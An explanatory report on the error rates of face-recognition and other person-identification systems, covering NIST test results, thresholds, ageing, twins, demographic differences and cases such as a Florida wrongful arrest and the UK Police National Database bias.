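# Error rates of person-identification systems and their consequences in policing, immigration enforcement and military targeting

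## What does a person-identification system do, and what counts as an error?

A person-identification system compares data about an unknown person, usually a photograph of their face, with records of known people and returns the closest matches. Police use these systems to find suspects, immigration authorities use them to check people and to find those they want to detain or deport, and armed forces use them to choose people to attack. Here, "targeting" means selecting a person for coercion, such as a stop, an arrest or a deportation, or for lethal force. Most of the measured evidence on errors concerns faces, and the evidence on military use is limited and largely unofficial.

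In August 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents him, says in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) that police arrested him because a face recognition program had wrongly returned him as a possible match for a man in a grainy image. Prosecutors dropped all charges two months after the arrest.

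### From photograph to similarity score

Nearly all face recognition products follow the same sequence of steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology*, a briefing for US legislators, groups them into detection, feature extraction and comparison. An operator submits a *probe*, the image of the unknown person. The software finds and aligns the face, and may resize or enhance it. A neural network then converts the face into a *template*, a list of numbers also called a feature vector or an embedding.

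Developers train the network to produce templates that lie close together for two photographs of the same person and far apart for photographs of different people. The numbers in a template are not facial measurements that somebody could check with a ruler, and even the developers usually can't tell what each one represents.

A comparator takes two templates and produces a single number, the *similarity score*. According to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, the code for this step is usually quite simple. Most of the difference between a good algorithm and a poor one therefore comes from how they create the templates.

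The system reports a match when the score is at or above a *threshold*. In *Face Recognition*, a lecture from the US standards institute NIST, Grother (2026) says the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. A bank worried about impostors will want a high threshold, while a detective with no other lead may prefer a low one.

Algorithms score on different scales, so their scores can't be compared directly. Grother gives four algorithms' scores for the same two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. Two algorithms from 2014 gave 2521 and 0.562, and both failed to match the photographs. Although 0.562 is higher than Paravision's 0.4118, about one in 500 pairs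 of different people would score that high on the older algorithm. Nearly one in two pairs would reach 2521 on the other 2014 algorithm.

### Verification and search

In *one-to-one verification*, a person claims an identity, and the software compares that person's face with one stored photograph. Phone unlocking and passport checks work this way. In a *one-to-many search*, there is no claimed identity to check, so the software compares the probe image with every image in a *gallery* of known people. The gallery may hold millions of driving-licence photographs, or it may be a *watchlist*, a short gallery of wanted people.

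A false match harms different people in the two settings. At a phone or a passport gate, it lets an impostor in, which mainly harms the system's owner. A failure to match there is often just a nuisance, since the user can try again. In a search, as NIST explained when it published a large study of face recognition in 2019, a false match puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. That person may not know about the search.

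Searches take two forms, and much confusion about accuracy comes from failing to distinguish them. A *threshold search* returns only the people whose score reaches the threshold, and often returns nobody. An *investigative search* has no threshold and returns a fixed number of candidates, ranked by score, for a person to review. In a one-to-many test report by NIST (2021), T is the threshold, T = 0 means investigation and T > 0 means identification.

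Grother illustrates this with a search whose eight best candidates score 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. An investigative search for eight candidates returns all of them, including the last, who hardly resembles the probe. A threshold search with T = 3.0 returns only the first. If the right person is the one who scored 2.998, the threshold search misses them by 0.002.

If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, the threshold search may correctly return no candidates. The investigative search still returns eight, all of them wrong, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in this situation at 100%. Avoiding a misidentification then depends on the human reviewer. This is difficult because the top candidate is likely to be a *lookalike*, the person in the gallery who most closely resembles the person in the probe.

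The distinction is somewhat less clear in real systems, because an operator can generally adjust both how many top matches to return and how similar a face must be to count. The UK's National Physical Laboratory, NPL (2025), describes these settings in a report on search software for British police, which covers searches with images from past events and searches with photos that officers take on mobile devices. An operator can also lower the threshold until the search returns a match. In an example that Grother bases on Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police, a threshold of 45 returns nothing. Lowering it to 42 returns two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8, although neither face is any more similar to the probe than before.

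### How testers count errors

Single comparisons have two error rates. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system reports as a match. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of one person that the system fails to report as a match. Grother cites Apple's figure of about one in a million for the FMR of its Face ID phone lock.

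A search compares the probe with every entry in the gallery, so a larger gallery usually means more chances of a false match. Searches therefore need their own error measures, which depend on whether the search is *mated* (the person in the probe is in the gallery) or *non-mated* (the person is absent).

- The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one person at or above the threshold.
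- The *false negative identification rate* (FNIR) is the share of mated searches that fail to return the right person. Some testers give its complement: in a companion report, NPL (2025) uses a "true positive identification rate", so that 98% there corresponds to an FNIR of 2%.
- *Precision* is the share of the people flagged by a system who are correctly flagged.

Precision is the closest of the three measures to what an officer with a result wants to know. Testers report it less readily because, unlike the other two, it changes with the proportion of mated searches even when the algorithm and threshold stay the same.

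A made-up example of 1,000 threshold searches, 200 mated and 800 non-mated, shows how the measures are related. For simplicity, each search returns either one person or nobody, and a mated search never returns the wrong person.

| Threshold | Mated: right person returned | Mated: right person missed | Non-mated: wrong person flagged | Non-mated: nobody flagged | FNIR | FPIR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
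| Low | 190 | 10 | 40 | 760 | 5% | 5% | 83% |
| Middle | 180 | 20 | 8 | 792 | 10% | 1% | 96% |
| High | 160 | 40 | 2 | 798 | 20% | 0.25% | 99% |

At the middle threshold, the system misses 20 of the 200 people it should find, an FNIR of 10%, and flags someone in 8 of the 800 searches that should return nobody, an FPIR of 1%. It flags 188 people, 180 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 96%. The high threshold cuts the false alarms from eight to two but misses another 20 of the 200. Compared with the middle threshold, the low one finds ten more of the 200 but adds 32 false alarms.

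This tradeoff is unavoidable for any given algorithm and set of images, because raising the threshold can never increase the FPIR or reduce the FNIR. Improving both rates at once requires a better algorithm or better photographs. Testers therefore plot one rate against the other across all thresholds, in a detection error tradeoff curve. An "accuracy" figure based on one type of error is close to meaningless without its threshold, because the rate of the other type could be almost anything.

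The FNIR also depends on how many candidates the reviewer examines. NIST's 2021 report writes it as FNIR(N, R, T), where N is the number of people in the gallery, R the number of candidates examined and T the threshold. Examining fifty candidates instead of one can only reduce the misses, but it gives the reviewer many more wrong faces to reject. The FPIR depends only on N and T. At T = 0 it is uninformative, because every non-mated search returns somebody. A low FPIR in a threshold test therefore doesn't show that an investigative search with the same algorithm will rarely return the wrong person.

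All these rates depend on the tester knowing who is who, and sometimes the tester does not. In results from a gallery of 12 million mugshots, Grother found high scores between supposedly different people. Some came from twins and siblings, and others from labelling errors, in which one person appeared under two identities and the algorithm was right to match them.

### What a "93 percent match" means

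A similarity score is easily misdescribed, as the figure in the Dillon case shows. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which is one party's account, the investigating officer wrote in his notes, and then in the warrant application, that the photographs "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The trade publication Biometric Update, in *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, more accurately called the number a similarity score.

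On the technical point the complaint is right. Depending on the product, a similarity score may appear as a percentage, as a number between zero and 1,000, or on some other scale, and 93% does not mean a 93% probability that the candidate is the suspect. The percent sign is a matter of display. Getting from a score to a probability takes more information, which the rule for updating odds makes explicit:

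odds after the search = odds before the search × (probability of such a score if the two images show the same person ÷ probability of such a score if they show different people)

The score on the screen gives neither the ratio nor the odds before the search. Estimating the ratio requires test results for that algorithm on images as poor as the probe, and must allow for the fact that the candidate is the best scorer from an entire gallery, not a stranger picked at random. Estimating the odds requires some idea of how likely the culprit was to be in the gallery. If the culprit is not in the gallery, the top candidate cannot be the culprit, whether the score is 93 or 99.

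At most one person on a candidate list can be the person in the probe, so a list of twenty people contains at least nineteen wrong ones, some perhaps with scores just below the first. According to the ACLU's complaint, there is no indication that the officer asked how many candidates the search had returned, how the others had scored, or which algorithm had produced the figure.

A correct identification also does not prove guilt. Had the search been correct, it would have established who was standing in a restaurant, but prosecutors would still have had to prove what that person did there. After Dillon sued, the Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs a face recognition database that police across Florida share, stated that results are "never 'matches'" and that an officer must establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, by independent means.

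### Other ways of identifying a person

Much of this also applies to systems that recognise fingerprints, irises or voices. They too reduce a sample to a template and compare it with stored ones, and NIST tests all three kinds. Its fingerprint evaluation, like its face tests, uses mated and non-mated searches and plots FPIR against FNIR, but for fingerprints NIST asks for candidate lists of 100 people. Gait recognition compares how people walk, which a camera can record from further away than it can capture a usable image of a face.

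A phone's location history, by contrast, tracks a device, and a licence-plate reader tracks cars. Linking either record to a particular person requires assuming that the person was carrying the phone or driving the car. Police ran a search of this kind for two vehicles registered to Dillon. The assumption can be wrong even when the record is accurate, and biometric error rates do not measure how often that happens.

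### Wrong person, wrong status, wrong place

People use "misidentification" loosely for several kinds of error. Usually it means that a system, or someone using it, mistakes one person for another, as in Dillon's case. The FMR and the FPIR measure this error, and better algorithms and images reduce it.

A system can also find the right person but attach the wrong status. A face search at a roadside stop might correctly name a driver whose file still shows a warrant that a court has withdrawn. An immigration database might list a citizen as deportable, or a military list might identify a civilian as a fighter. These searches would count as successes under every measure in the table above. The error is in the record, or in the judgement that put the person on the list, so even a perfect face recognition algorithm would not correct it.

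Finally, the name and status may be right but the place wrong. Officers may raid an address that the suspect left last year, or an armed force may strike a house because a wanted man's phone is inside, when he has lent it to a relative. The harm then falls on whoever is there, even though no system has identified them. NIST's face recognition tests measure errors about who is in an image, not errors of status or place.

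## How accurate is face recognition in NIST's tests, and under what conditions?

In NIST's tests, the best algorithms almost always find the right person among 12 million others if the photographs are good and someone reviews a candidate for every search. They miss more people when false alarms have to be rare. They also do worse with tiny or badly angled images, with people whose photograph on file dates from childhood, and with twins.

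### How the tests work

Until 2023 the tests were called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). NIST then split them in two, according to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests how well software recognises who is in an image. A second programme tests other kinds of photo analysis, such as estimating a person's age or detecting images that blend two faces into one.

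Developers send NIST compiled software libraries, which NIST can run without knowing how they work. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), these libraries are prototypes, mostly from commercial suppliers' laboratories. A result therefore doesn't necessarily describe the product that a police force has bought. NIST runs each library on photographs that developers never see and so can't use for training. This mimics normal use, since developers often have no access to their customers' images either.

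NIST's tests are free and open to developers from any country, and each developer may submit a new algorithm every four months. Newcomers can do well, as TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, did when it rose high in the one-to-many rankings in September 2026 (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*).

For the 2021 report, Grother and colleagues used six sets of images:

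- frontal mugshots
- mugshots in profile
- photographs from desktop webcams
- portraits from visa-type applications
- photographs from airport immigration lanes
- photographs from kiosks for registered travellers

The application portraits are the highest-quality travel images. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes them as taken by an attendant with a dedicated camera, with uniform pose, good exposure and no glasses. The photographs taken in immigration lanes, called border photographs, are of medium quality and vary in head pose, cropping and exposure. In the "visa-border" test, the border photograph is the probe and the portraits form the gallery. Nearly all the people in these images knew they were facing a camera. NIST separately tests recognition of uncooperative people in video.

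Each algorithm scores on its own scale, so NIST sets a separate threshold for each one to produce the same false positive rate, then compares their miss rates. For the one-to-many tables that rate is 0.3%, or three false alarms in 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery, according to *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the competing developers. A second set of tables uses no threshold and counts a miss whenever the right person isn't ranked first. An agency that copied a threshold from NIST's results could not expect the same false positive rate with its own cameras and gallery.

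NIST's tests have no pass mark, and Grother describes them as neither a certification nor a procurement exercise. In October 2026 NIST began to require a minimum one-to-one accuracy from new entrants to the one-to-many test, as Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, but the requirement applies only to taking the test, not to selling or using the software. A supplier's statement that NIST has tested its algorithm means very little by itself, because miss rates in a given scenario ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50% in the 2021 results.

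### What the best algorithms achieve

The share of searches that failed to return the matching face in NIST's tests fell from 5% in 2010 to 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, according to the trade magazine Machine Design. The large drop after 2014 came when developers adopted convolutional neural networks, which learn from examples what features of an image to use. By 2021, the most accurate algorithms missed about 0.1% of people when searching good portraits against 12 million mugshots.

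That last figure is for investigative searches, in which the right person only had to rank first and the FPIR is in effect 100%. The same applies to a March 2025 result, in which the developer Keyless matched 99.93% of webcam photographs to the right person among 1.6 million mugshots. Its miss rate of 0.07% ranked eleventh, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.

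Published accuracy figures often omit the match threshold. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* put the best mugshot result of 2023 at 99.88% "of 12 million faces". The 12 million is the size of the gallery, not the number of searches. The corresponding miss rate of 0.12% was a large improvement on the 2021 figure if the 2023 searches used a strict threshold, although the two figures alone appear to show no progress.

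The August 2026 results continued the trend. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between developers were narrowing, and suppliers were competing on harder tasks such as matching faces in profile. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that it had come first both on 12 million mugshots and on the visa-border test, where it had cut its errors by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. It gave neither the error rates nor the FPIR at which they were measured, so a 40% cut could mean a fall from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.2% to 0.12%.

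In a March 2026 result reported by Biometric Update, an algorithm from Iris ID failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photographs of the same person, at a false match rate of one in a million. The result is for one-to-one verification, not search. The algorithm ranked 112th among more than 350.

Algorithms miss considerably more people when false alarms must be rare. Grother and colleagues measured this effect in 2021 with the gallery of 12 million mugshots. They set the score threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the gallery returned anybody, an FPIR of 0.1%. At that setting, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in the gallery, and all the other leading algorithms in the comparison missed more than 8%. In thousands of these misses, the right person still ranked first, but with a score below the threshold.

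For the two best algorithms, the miss rate stayed fairly flat until the FPIR fell to about one in 400, and then rose steeply. Even an FPIR of one in 400 requires a very low false-alarm rate per comparison. The test included 331,201 non-mated searches, each against 12 million people, which makes almost 4 trillion comparisons. At that FPIR, there would be about 828 false alarms, or roughly one in 5 billion comparisons.

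The steep rise occurs because old or poor photographs lower the scores of some true matches into the range that twins, lookalikes and labelling errors also reach, so no threshold can separate them. Searches with all ten fingerprints do not have this limit. Algorithms have improved since 2021, so the miss rates above are out of date, but Grother's 2026 error curve for 12 million mugshots still shows the overlap.

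### Grother's conditions for success

Grother's June 2026 lecture, whose full title ends with "A Solved Problem?", begins with a test on his own face. He put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with later photographs, many of them bad. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked the portrait first, with a high score, for photographs in which he wore sunglasses, stood in shadow or had turned his head 60 degrees. In the 2026 version of the test, which used ten algorithms, the successful searches included a full profile and a photograph with his head tilted 55 degrees.

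The algorithms still had difficulty with a few photographs. For one, his portrait ranked first but with a weak score. For another, only one algorithm, from China, found him, and it ranked him fifteenth. In the worst case, he did not appear among the top 50 candidates. These demonstrations use one man's photographs, so they don't establish an error rate, but they show that an awkward pose or bad lighting no longer guarantees a miss.

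Grother then states that face search "will succeed 100% of the time" under five conditions:

- The algorithm is a recent and leading one.
- The person is in the database.
- The photograph there is no more than "X years old".
- Nobody has manipulated the image.
- The image has only limited quality problems, and so falls within the *capture envelope*, the range of image conditions within which an algorithm is expected to work.

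He adds caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks, demographic differences and the details of the application. The conditions are more demanding than they may look. X varies with the person's age and the algorithm, and a detective with a photograph of an unknown man usually can't tell whether the man is in the database. "Succeed" here means finding a person who is in the database, so the five conditions don't cover what a search returns when the person is absent.

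The capture envelope covers pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur, compression, distortion, closed eyes and anything that hides part of the face. For pose, Grother gives limits of 5 degrees for turning the head sideways (yaw), 5 degrees for tilting it up or down (pitch) and 8 degrees for leaning it towards a shoulder (roll). Passport photographs can meet these limits, but images from a camera above a shop door rarely will. Buyers can count on good results within the envelope, but the software can also work outside it. Grother's own profile photograph was far outside the pose limits, and the search still worked.

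### Small faces and turned heads

Grother warns that poor images can cause more false matches as well as more misses. He contrasts a standard mugshot, which has about 6 megapixels, with a face of only 32 by 24 pixels, such as might come from the far corner of a video frame. When an algorithm compared a face that small with a somewhat larger one of a different person, it gave them a high similarity score. At a given threshold, the false match rate for such images was higher than usual. He advises keeping anomalous images out of the neural network altogether.

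The evidence is mixed on whether poor image quality increases false positives. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, cites earlier work in which heavy blur or very low resolution in the probe raised the FPIR. But in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment on computer-generated faces degraded step by step, blur and low resolution mainly caused misses. False positives were generally most common when the images were close to their original quality, probably because clear images raise the scores of both true and false matches. The exceptions were low contrast and excessive brightness, which could produce many false positives. Even so, the highest false negative rates in the experiment were about 20 times the highest false positive rates.

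Both findings can be right. The experiment used one algorithm and artificial faces. Moderate blur may well lower everyone's scores, while a face of a few hundred pixels gets an erratic score because it resembles almost nothing in the training data. An investigator can't safely assume that either result applies to an untested algorithm. A ratio of 20 between misses and false positives is also less reassuring in a large gallery, where one search involves millions of comparisons.

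*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) found that the quality of the probe affected performance far more than the make-up of the gallery. The researchers took good photographs, blurred some and shrank others to 18 by 18 or 14 by 14 pixels before enlarging them again. They searched these and the originals against nine galleries, which differed in how many people they held and in how many photographs of each.

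Software that rates each image and rejects the bad ones would be an imperfect safeguard, because poor quality ratings do not always predict a failure to match. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) describes tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency that showed this. A filter strict enough to reject the tiny faces that worry Grother would also reject some photographs that a good algorithm could have matched.

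In Grother's chart of error rates against yaw, turning the head also increases both the false non-match rate and the false match rate, so changing the threshold can't reduce both.

Algorithms have improved at matching side views of faces. By 2021 a few could match side views to frontal photographs about as accurately as the best algorithms of 2010 matched one frontal photograph to another. In August 2025 Biometric Update reported Paravision's claim that its newest algorithm made two thirds fewer errors than its predecessor in searches with full-profile mugshots. The reduction was only 6.9% for one-to-one comparisons between border and kiosk photographs.

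In the 2021 tests, even the more accurate algorithms often had error rates above 20% on kiosk photographs, compared with near 0.1% on good mugshots. Although the kiosks are in an official setting, they were not designed for automated face recognition, and travellers look down at the screen or stand partly out of the frame.

### Ageing

Because faces change, the similarity score between two photographs of the same person falls as the time between them increases. To measure this, Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million photographs taken up to 18 years later. At a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%, the passage of time increased misses considerably more for every algorithm than enlarging the gallery from 640,000 to 12 million people did.

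The more accurate algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four. Apart from better software, the only remedy is to take a new photograph from time to time, as passport offices do, but a police force can't do that with a person it arrested once, long ago.

Teenagers' faces change fastest. Grother reports results for a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, based on 3.8 million searches of a gallery of 1.6 million people, with balanced numbers of each sex and age group. Among people enrolled as young teenagers and searched ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. Grother gives no FPIR for these two rates, so they are better evidence of the effect of ageing than of the miss rate an agency should expect at a particular threshold.

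Accuracy was highest for people aged 30 to 60. Men were generally easier to recognise than women, except in the teenage years. Some other algorithms did much better on the same task. Grother compares Clearview AI's results with those of NEC and Idemia. A Panasonic algorithm's miss rates rose only slowly between the tenth year and the fifteenth.

A miss caused by ageing can put someone else at risk. If an investigative search misses a 24-year-old man whose only gallery photograph shows him at 14, it ranks a lookalike first.

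### Twins

Besides missing matches when a person has aged, face recognition can mistake one twin for the other. When Grother and colleagues added a photograph of one twin to a gallery of 640,000 mugshots and searched with photographs of the other, they got false positives. NIST has since set up a separate test of whether algorithms can tell twins apart, which Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*. Apple similarly warns that its phone lock is more likely to make a false match for twins, siblings who look alike, and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed.

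Twins are too common to ignore. Grother puts identical twins at 0.7% of the US population and fraternal twins at 2.4%. A representative gallery of 12 million people would therefore include about 84,000 who have an identical twin. Sharper photographs may help a human examiner, who can look for a scar or a mole. Grother thinks people may still outperform software at telling twins apart.

### Old algorithms

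The best results above all come from recent software, which agencies do not always use. Older algorithms can miss matches, as the two from 2014 did with John Lennon's photographs. Grother lists the use of outdated algorithms as a separate risk and recommends contracts that let an agency replace its algorithm regularly. His evidence includes the algorithms submitted by one American company, Rank One Computing. Their false non-match rate, measured at a false match rate of one in a million, fell substantially between 2017 and 2026.

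Versions of the same company's software can differ greatly in accuracy. In the 2021 tests, one version of NEC's algorithm missed twenty times as many people as another, but prepared templates much faster. To apply a NIST result to a particular arrest, a court would need to know which version the police used and whether the probe image resembled the photographs in the test.

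## Do error rates differ between groups of people, and why?

Most algorithms make false matches far more often for some groups than for others, even in good photographs. In NIST's tests, false match rates are usually higher for women, people born in Africa or Asia, and the oldest and youngest people. Miss rates vary less, and much of that variation is due to poor photography. Researchers use the term *demographic differential* for a difference in an error rate between groups defined by sex, age, race or region of birth.

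### The 2019 study

The standard reference is Part 3 of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019, NISTIR 8280). NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from State Department, Department of Homeland Security and FBI databases, which also recorded each person's age, sex, and race or country of birth. None came from social media or surveillance video.

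In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Algorithms developed in the United States had the highest false positive rates for American Indians. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces.

NIST tested searches only on a set of 1.6 million American mugshots. African American women had the highest false positive rates in these searches, although not with every algorithm. The algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate.

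Press reports often confuse these results with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of software that guesses a person's sex and doesn't identify anyone.

### Two errors with different causes

NIST's current results page, *FRTE Demographics*, explains misses and false matches separately. Misses depend strongly on the photograph. Bad lighting can leave dark skin under-exposed or fair skin over-exposed. If nobody adjusts the camera for a very tall or very short traveller, it captures the face at an angle. Both problems can make misses more common in one group than in another, and better cameras and lighting would reduce these misses.

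False matches occur even with excellent photographs. They are more common in a group when the algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from that group than to pairs from other groups. The same threshold applies to everyone, so more of that group's pairs reach it.

A modest shift in scores can produce a very large difference in error rates between groups. Suppose that the scores from comparing pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and that the threshold for a match is four standard deviations above the average. About one pair in 32,000 will reach it. If one group's scores are one standard deviation higher, about one pair in 740 will reach it, which is 43 times as many. The effect is so large because thresholds lie far out in the tail of the curve, where a small shift greatly changes the number of pairs that reach them.

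NIST suggests that the scores may shift because a group is under-represented in the photographs used for training. A network trained on few faces from a group has little data for learning to tell them apart. NIST also attributes false matches to anatomical similarity. Both explanations can be true, because the similarity an algorithm measures between two faces depends on which features it has learned to use. The results for algorithms developed in Asia fit the training explanation, but the 2019 study did not investigate causes, and a developer's country is only a rough guide to its training data.

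### One algorithm at one threshold

Grother shows how large the differences can be with a one-to-one algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. The test used high-quality application portraits and a threshold that gave an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. At that threshold, the FMR was:

- about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35
- about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under
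- about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65

The false match rate for the Nigerian women is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. Each rate is for pairs within the group, such as two Nigerian women over 65. The overall rate also includes pairs who differ in sex, age or origin and so rarely match, which is probably why it is lower than even the Polish men's rate. In Grother's chart for men aged 20 to 35, the false match rate for pairs from distant parts of the world is often around one in a million.

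An impostor at a border would therefore be most likely to get through with the passport of someone of the same sex, age and origin. An owner who tested the system only on random pairs of people would greatly underestimate the risk of accepting such an impostor.

Grother examines whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased, using one that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. It and some other Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces, probably because their developers trained them on many Chinese faces. But the highest rate in CloudWalk's chart is about 1 in 150, at a threshold with the same overall FMR of 0.00003. Training on more faces from one group can apparently lower that group's rate without lowering the rates for others.

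### Searches across eight groups

The results for single comparisons don't necessarily apply to searches. Some search algorithms make one comparison after another and sort the scores, and therefore have the same differences in error rates between groups. Others work differently, so NIST says they need separate tests.

Grother uses the same kinds of images as the visa-border test to compare 38 search algorithms on eight groups: women and men born in East Asia, Eastern Europe, South Asia and West Africa. For each algorithm, he sets the threshold so that about one in 500 searches for Eastern European women who aren't in the gallery wrongly returns a match. He uses the same threshold for the other seven groups.

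The chart shows a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 16 for East Asian women, about 30 times the rate for Eastern European women, and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. The algorithms differ widely. The highest rate for any group was not much above 1 in 200 with one algorithm and about 40% with another.

A group's false positive rate also depends on who is in the gallery, because false matches come mostly from a person's own group. Grother gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The FMR is 1 in 100,000 within the smaller group, 1 in 10 million within the larger, and zero between them. A search for someone from the smaller group who is not in the gallery then has an FPIR of about 20%, compared with 0.8% for the larger group. If the smaller group made up more of the gallery, its members would have even more false matches.

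### The Police National Database

British police have used face search on the Police National Database for more than a decade. They run about 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the search algorithm, which the German company Cognitec made.

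The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers from the Police Cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for them among about 180,000 police custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. When no minimum match score was set, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for which the database held a photograph of that person.

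The differences appeared in the 3,914 non-mated searches. This table gives the FPIR for each group at five thresholds on Cognitec's own scale. The last row gives the FNIR for everyone. A search counted as a miss if the right person was not among the first two candidates.

| Person in the probe | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
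| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FNIR, everyone | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 8.1% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the algorithm returned a false positive in 9.9% of searches for Black women and 0.1% of searches for white women. News reports gave this as a ratio of almost 100. The gap is real, but the ratio is imprecise, because the 0.04% rate for all white volunteers can amount to only about one false positive. The test also included only 60 Black women, so their 9.9% rate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

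Error rates differed greatly between Black men and Black women, which the combined figures for Black people don't show. Black men had few false positives at a threshold of 0.80, but at 0.90 the algorithm missed 17% of them, the highest rate of any group, compared with 1% of Asian men.

Age had a different effect than in NIST's tests. At a threshold of 0.80, volunteers in their twenties had an FPIR of 5.2%, and those aged 42 or over only 0.1%. The gallery may explain this, since three quarters of the people in it were 40 or younger when police photographed them, which left older volunteers with fewer potential lookalikes.

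A false match harms someone in the gallery, usually from the same group as the person in the probe, so who is at risk depends partly on whose photographs the police submit. The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect by weighting the searches to match arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men were about 7% of those arrested but 27% of those wrongly ranked first, and Black women were 1% of those arrested but 9% of those wrongly ranked first. With no threshold, their shares of those wrongly ranked first were 19% and 4%. These are hypothetical figures for a balanced gallery, and the real database is not balanced.

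The test conditions were also easier than those in police work. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, while the images police search with come from security cameras, doorbells and social media. The gallery police search is also about 100 times as large, which would usually produce more false positives at the same threshold.

### What the police and the government did

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order, after forces complained that searches were producing too few leads. The council's documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to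 14%.

The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many correct matches the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the people who were in the gallery. Either many of the police's lost leads were false, in which case the higher threshold did little damage to investigations, or their images were so much worse than the test images that correct matches scored low as well. If the images were that much worse, the laboratory's results are a poor guide to how often the police were finding the right person.

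The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the Home Office says that at the operational setting the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the gallery. In the laboratory's table, the rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower. If the Home Office took its figure from this test, the operational threshold was in that range, where about 10% or more of searches for Black women who were not in the gallery still returned somebody. The Home Office described this as a bias "in a limited set of circumstances".

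It also said that officers always review the results, that the police had reissued their training, and that it had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. As of November 2025, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that the data protection regulator had not heard of the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

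The Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm, which it said could run at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". A lack of statistically significant variation doesn't rule out a real difference. At a threshold of 0.85, the old algorithm's differences weren't statistically significant either, although Black women had a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1.2% and white volunteers had no false positives. A test with a few hundred volunteers can easily miss a difference that would matter over 25,000 searches a month.

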